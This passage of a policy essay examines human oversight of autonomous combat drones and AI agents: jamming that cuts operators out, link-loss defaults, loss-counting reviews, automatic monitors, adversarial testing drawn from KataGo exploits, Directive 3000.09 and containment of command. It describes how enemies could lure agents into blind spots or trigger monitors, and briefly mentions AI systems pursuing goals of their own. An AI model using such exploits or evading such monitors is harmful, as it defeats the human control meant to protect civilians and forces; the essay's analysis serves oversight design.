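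According to Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, this software came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range explosive drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing ones. The military gain seems large. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Part of this increase comes from relying less on the pilot's skill, so resistance to jamming does not explain all of it.

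In the model's terms, the human's win rate under jamming may be close to zero, because the human cannot control the drone at all. A force in that position can sensibly give up the override for the last part of the flight. The same CSIS report adds that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. If so, some tricks would fool the supervisor but not the agent, and overriding the agent would then be the mistake the enemy wanted.

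A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "still raw, unfinished tech" in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* and said it handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. He expected more drones to be controlled through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. A cable keeps the supervisor connected, but it limits the drone's range and would be useless in a dogfight.

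*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, pilots still flew the drones by hand until the final approach, and that full autonomy was hardly desirable militarily even if it was technically possible. But the Bumblebee, which a company of Eric Schmidt's makes and a Ukrainian brigade uses, can pick out a target, lock on and attack under jamming, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

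Tan reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. CSIS considers it the closest anyone has come to full autonomy. On 6 July 2026 another Russian drone, a Molniya, hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the area, but its software reportedly chose what to hit, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. The drone could operate without remote-piloting parts. Ukraine had no link to jam, and a Russian supervisor had no way to stop it.

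Jamming can also make the remaining attacks less discriminate. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, wrote in December 2026 that two layers of electronic defences over Kyiv stopped drones guided by GPS or radio. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that Russia was therefore hitting the city "practically 'at random'" with drones that guided themselves. Beskrestnov did not say how many got through this way. A working link might not have spared anyone either, because Russian crews have attacked Ukrainian cities deliberately throughout the war.

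This evidence firmly supports the claim that jamming can remove the human from the loop, but it is much weaker evidence about exploits. None of these reports describes an enemy luring a drone into a blind spot and then jamming the link to keep the operator from intervening. Most of the drones are also cheap and fly only one way, so a force loses little by letting them continue. The same choice would be riskier with an expensive aircraft that is meant to return.

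### What the agent does when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what an agent will do without its supervisor. The main options are to continue the mission, hold fire or return to base, and an enemy who learns which one they chose can exploit it.

An agent that continues is the hardest to stop by jamming, which is why this option has spread in Ukraine. But it lets an enemy set up an exploit and then jam the link so that the supervisor can't intervene. Continuing only against targets that a person has already approved reduces the danger to others, though the approval can go out of date. Tan imagines a swarm launched at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance had detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. An enemy could exploit the delay by leaving decoys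 where the formation had been or by moving the tanks among civilian vehicles.

An agent that holds fire whenever it loses its link to a human operator cannot shoot the wrong target unsupervised, but an enemy can then stop it from firing by jamming the link. Russia has fitted some of its Shahed attack drones with jammers to suppress Ukraine's interceptor drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. A US analyst thought the early results looked mixed. A jammer that cut the link would fully protect a Shahed from an interceptor that followed this rule.

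Returning to base saves the aircraft if it can get away, but gives up the mission. An enemy could clear an area of aircraft by jamming it, wait along the likely route home, or follow the aircraft to find its base. If the aircraft navigates by GPS, false signals could lead it somewhere else. A one-way drone may have no means of landing, so its designers would have to make it crash or destroy itself instead.

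Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. It does not prescribe a single response to every loss of contact. A jammed agent may therefore continue for a while, but it must stop once it can no longer stay within those limits. An enemy who knew the time limit could try to hide until it ran out.

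On win rates alone, continuing to fight under jamming will often look better than holding fire. Suppose an agent that holds fire wins 30 percent of its jammed fights, while one that continues wins 90 percent of ordinary fights and 10 percent of those in which the enemy exploits a blind spot. Continuing then wins more often unless the enemy exploits a blind spot in more than three-quarters of the jammed fights. But win rates leave out the civilians a mistaken agent might kill, and over a city, counting them could easily reverse the comparison. A force could set a different default for each mission, such as continuing over open sea and holding fire near civilians, but that would give an enemy a reason to fight near civilians.

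## Can people oversee combat agents between engagements instead of during them?

A supervisor who has lost the link to an aircraft cannot save it in that fight, but can still decide whether to send the next one. This suggests a middle position between supporters and sceptics of human oversight. People may be too slow to rescue one aircraft but fast enough to notice that the force is losing too many, withdraw the agent and repair it. They would have hours or days for this, and could study recordings and rerun the fights in a simulator.

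People who oversee agents between engagements would also need less insight at first. A supervisor has to recognise a lure during the fight, but a commander can count an agent's defeats afterwards and ground it if there is a run of them.

### How quickly losses reveal an exploit

Suppose again that an agent wins 90 percent of ordinary fights and 10 percent of exploited ones, and that commanders ground it after three losses in a row. Bad luck alone would trigger this rule about once in 1,100 fights. If an enemy started to exploit the agent in 90 percent of its fights, commanders would ground it after four or five fights on average, and it would have lost about four of them.

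An enemy could avoid attention by using the exploit less. If it used the exploit in only 20 percent of fights, the rule would take about 75 fights to trigger, and the agent would lose about 20 of them instead of the usual seven or eight. A rule that tracked the overall loss rate would probably react sooner. But an enemy that uses the exploit less also does less damage, so even a crude rule helps.

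Counting losses works less well when they are normal or unexplained. A one-way drone never returns, and its operators may not know whether a trick, jamming or a crash kept it from hitting its target. To repair the agent, analysts also need to know what it detected and why it acted as it did. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed legislation that would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Such records would help only if the weapon transmitted them before the enemy destroyed it.

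Oversight between engagements also requires the fights to happen one after another. A force that sent 100 aircraft into separate fights at once, with the enemy exploiting 90 percent of them, would lose about 82 before anyone could count the losses. The losses therefore depend partly on how much of the force commanders commit before the first review.

### Limits on area, time and shots

Commanders can set limits in advance on where an agent may fight, how long it may fight and how many shots it may fire. These limits work without a radio link, and even if nobody recognises an exploit.

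Limiting the area an agent can operate in stops an enemy from luring it far from the base it guards. But the agent has to know where it is, so false GPS signals could in effect move the boundary. An enemy who worked out where the boundary was could also retreat across it whenever a fight went badly.

A time limit brings the agent back regularly, so people can inspect it or change its software. The limit does little during a fight, because no practical limit would be as short as the AlphaDogfight rounds, which took under two minutes. The enemy can also wait for the agent to leave.

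A limit on shots is most useful against decoys. In the earlier example of an agent tricked into firing eight missiles, a supervisor who needed 14 seconds saved six of them. A two-shot limit would have saved the same six without a supervisor. But if two decoys use up the agent's allowance, it cannot fire at a real attacker behind them.

All three limits reduce the harm a failing agent can do before someone corrects it. They do much less to protect the agent itself, since an enemy can ambush an aircraft well inside its permitted area and time.

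### Monitors that take over automatically

A monitor is separate software that watches the agent and switches to a simpler controller when it detects danger. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System does something similar for human pilots. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If it is almost too late to avoid the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, perhaps after losing consciousness, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control.

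An aircraft at 5,000 feet that is descending at 500 feet per second will hit the ground in ten seconds. If it needs 1,500 feet to pull out, it has to start within seven. Software can calculate the last safe moment and intervene only then, so it seldom interrupts a pilot who is diving on purpose. A person watching from elsewhere would need much of the seven seconds to notice the problem.

A ground-collision monitor works because the ground does not adapt and the right response is nearly always to climb. An exploit is much harder to define in advance. In the imagined dive, the monitor would keep the agent from hitting the ground, but the second fighter could be waiting well above the height where the monitor acts. Designers could add other triggers, such as low fuel or several enemy aircraft within range, but only for dangers that they had thought of and that the sensors could detect. A monitor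 that relied on the agent's own confidence would have reacted too late in most of KataGo's lost games.

An enemy could also trigger the monitor deliberately. If an agent always pulls up at the same height, an opponent can lure it down to that height and be ready for the pull-up. The simpler controller therefore has blind spots too, although engineers can examine a few fixed rules far more thoroughly than a large neural network.

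### Attack testing before use

Developers can look for exploits themselves by training adversarial policies against a frozen copy of their agent. This takes less computing than building the agent. Tseng and colleagues report that the successful attacks on KataGo's defended networks took 5 to 26 percent of the computing used to train those networks. A developer who used as much computing for attack testing as for training could therefore run about 4 to 20 such searches.

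The searches may keep finding the same kind of attack, though. Tseng and colleagues started some of theirs from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. One of these searches found the new gift attack, but another, against a different defended network, found a ring attack again. A search that finds nothing is therefore only modest evidence that the agent is safe. Testers should start from many different points, and they have to repeat the searches after each repair.

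### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already includes several of these measures. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest publicly known version was issued in January 2023, requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive doesn't specify how testers should imitate such an adversary, so some might have pilots improvise tricks for a week, while others might spend months training adversarial policies.

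The directive requires a weapon to stop or consult an operator when it cannot keep within its commander's limits. It also requires clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and a display that shows the system's status and which actions are left to the operator. The directive defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition sets no minimum time for the operator to act, so a weapon could meet it while leaving the operator only a few seconds.

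Unless a weapon falls into an exempt category, the directive requires three senior officials to approve it before formal development and three to approve it before fielding. After that, the armed service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in it or its surroundings call for more testing. The directive has no rule about how many losses should ground a weapon, so commanders are left to decide when to ground one, which is the main decision in oversight between engagements.

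The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered a review every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. In mid-August the department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new one since.

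The memorandum calls for faster AI adoption and fewer barriers to deployment, but also for systems that are robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A force that reviewed its agents only after each mission could arguably meet that definition.

A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against an update that compressed testing or limited the human judgement of commanders and operators. Significantly weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, he wrote, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). For exploits, shorter testing would be more serious than limits on human judgement, because much of the evidence suggests that operators will struggle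 to catch flaws that testers miss.

International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the text. The governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Because there is no text yet, it is also unclear whether the rules would require human control during each engagement or accept limits and reviews instead.

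### Repairs and the next exploit

Known attacks on KataGo were easy to block, and new repairs need not undo old ones. Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race between KataGo and its attackers, in which KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker more than 95 percent of the time and kept beating the earlier ones.

But new variants of the attack appeared after the repairs. Although the arms race made the program harder to beat when it searched a lot, an attacker that had never played against its earlier versions still won over 60 percent of games at a low level of search. Training the attacker to reach that win rate took the equivalent of 500 days on one V100, a graphics processor from 2017, or about five days on 100 of them if the work divided perfectly. Training it to win when the program searched four times as much took slightly more than four times the computing.

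Whether repairs are fast enough depends on how quickly the enemy finds something else. If the enemy looks for a new exploit only after each repair, the share of the war during which it has a working exploit is

repair time / (repair time + search time)

Repair time here runs from the first use of an exploit until every aircraft has the fix. Search time runs from that point until the enemy has another exploit. If repairs take 10 days and searches take 30, the enemy has a working exploit 25 percent of the time. If those times are swapped, the figure is 75 percent. Grounding the agent during repairs would prevent most of the losses, but the force would have to fight without it for nearly the same share of the war.

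The formula underestimates the risk if the enemy has collected several exploits in advance. The enemy could then switch to the next exploit as soon as each repair was finished, and the agent would be exploitable nearly all the time until the exploits ran out.

The spread of guidance software in Ukraine, the obvious place to look for real repair times, measures how fast armed forces adopt a new capability. It does not measure how fast they can fix a flaw that an enemy has started to exploit, or how long the enemy then needs to find another.

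Retraining may also be the quickest part of a repair. Analysts first have to reproduce the exploit, and after retraining, engineers have to check that the change hasn't damaged anything else. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to show before fielding that they can reprogram a weapon fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour, but it sets no deadline.

Some safeguards could slow repairs. A modified weapon may fall outside its original approval if the repair substantially changes its algorithms or if the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed substantially. It would then need new senior reviews before development and before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives them for urgent military need. The White House memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.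 This is a sensible protection against sabotage, but it adds a step before a manufacturer can send out a fix. A force could shorten the delay by agreeing in peacetime which kinds of repair need only a quick check.

### Fleets of different agents

If all of a force's aircraft run the same agent, one exploit threatens all of them. If the force splits its aircraft equally among four agents and the exploit works on only one agent, three-quarters of the aircraft are safe from it. Commanders would also notice the problem sooner, because aircraft running that agent would suddenly lose far more often than the others.

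However, variety only helps if the agents don't share the same weaknesses. The ring weakness is widespread among Go programs, including the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built. They suspect the cause is self-play, the training method these programs share. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may rarely explore unusual positions. If they are right, buying agents from four companies that all use the same training method would not help much. Testers should try every exploit they find against the whole fleet to see how much protection the variety gives.

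Mixing in weaker agents also lowers the win rate in periods without an exploit. If the best agent won 90 percent of ordinary fights and the other three each won 84 percent, an equal mix would win 85.5 percent, 4.5 points less than the best agent alone. The force would also have to test and repair four agents instead of one.

### Limiting how much one failure can reach

A single failure can spread through shared command as well as shared software. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that human forces have a safeguard because officers and soldiers can, in rare cases, question or refuse a corrupted order. As machines replace them, control of a decisive share of the force may become concentrated at fewer points in the chain of command. For example, a lead drone might receive an order to suppress air defences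 in a sector and then direct every aircraft in the swarm by itself.

Torges proposes safeguards modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. The most relevant to exploits is containment, which means limiting how much of the force any one point of command can reach and avoiding weaknesses that all its parts share.

The argument is mainly about hackers, insiders who might stage a coup, and AI systems that make catastrophic mistakes or pursue goals of their own. But it also applies to an enemy who tricks an agent by manoeuvring. If one lead drone directs 40 others and an enemy lures it into a disastrous plan, all 40 may follow. With four lead drones directing ten each, the same trick would put only ten at risk. If the four leads run identical software, though, the enemy can repeat the trick on each one, so dividing command works best when the software differs too.

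Torges thinks armed forces have good reasons to adopt containment because it protects the commander's control, whereas commanders often resist checks on their own orders. This seems right about hacking, but the incentive may be weaker for exploits, because four separate groups will usually coordinate less well than one. Armed forces would notice the poorer coordination in every exercise but see the benefit only after an enemy finds a blind spot.

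### Points at which people re-enter the decision

The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, assumes that states will field fully autonomous weapons and that these weapons can comply with the law of war. Jensen and Sharp propose building "reentry" command pathways into them, so that a commander can take back control in the rare situations that the machine's data do not cover. Their example is Petrov's decision in 1983.

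Jensen and Sharp expect people to be reluctant to use these re-entry pathways, and more so as the weapons build a good track record. States would therefore have to keep stressing that re-entry is sometimes right. Jensen and Sharp also want to hold people responsible if they intervene without good reason and make things worse, but not if the intervention was justified in the circumstances, however badly it turned out.

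That last protection is important, but the proposal may still discourage people from stepping in. Jensen and Sharp discuss penalties for wrongful intervention but none for a supervisor who sees an exploit happening and doesn't intervene. A nervous officer would find it safer to do nothing. Armed forces could correct this by reviewing failures to intervene the same way as false overrides.

The proposal also relies on people to recognise when they should step back in, which supervisors find hardest. Requiring fresh approval at fixed points would avoid this. These points might be before each flight, after three losses in the agent's unit, or before anyone reloads its weapons. Without approval, the agent would stay on the ground, so no one would have to overrule it in the middle of a fight. Approval could become routine, though, as it reportedly did for the officers who reviewed Lavender's targets.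 A short list of recent losses and anything unusual about them would at least give the approving officer something to judge.

### An exploit saved for the first day

Reviews and repairs help only if the force survives its first losses. An enemy who found a reliable exploit in peacetime could keep it secret, use it against as many aircraft as possible on the first day of a war, and perhaps decide the war before anyone had reviewed those losses.

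With the same invented numbers, a force that committed 200 identical aircraft at once would lose about 164. If it sent them in waves of 20 and stopped to review the results, it would lose about 16 in the first wave and could hold back the other 180. But an attack in small waves may fail even if the enemy has no blind spot to exploit. A force that needs most of its aircraft at once to stop an invasion fleet cannot send 20 and wait. It could still keep a quarter in reserve, preferably flown by a different agent or by human pilots. It would then lose about 123 of the 150 it committed and have 77 left, compared with 36 if it had sent all 200.

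The enemy would also be taking a risk. An exploit that worked in a simulator may fail against real aircraft, and a routine software update may have removed it by accident. Testing would reduce the uncertainty but might reveal the exploit. An enemy planning a war around an untested exploit would have reason to hesitate, although a single border incident might be enough to test it.

Supervision during the fights would not necessarily work better. If 200 fights began within the same minute, each would need its own supervisor, and most of the supervisors might be seeing the exploit for the first time. Their reports could still help turn back aircraft that had not yet reached the enemy, so a review between engagements might sometimes take minutes instead of days.

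The objection is hardest to answer for defences against mass attacks, because a ship or base under fire from many missiles cannot hold back most of its interceptors to see how the first ones perform. Yet Directive 3000.09 exempts these defences from the senior reviews if they are human-supervised and target objects, not people. They must still pass the directive's testing against adaptive adversaries, which may be the only chance to find an exploit in these weapons before an enemy uses it.
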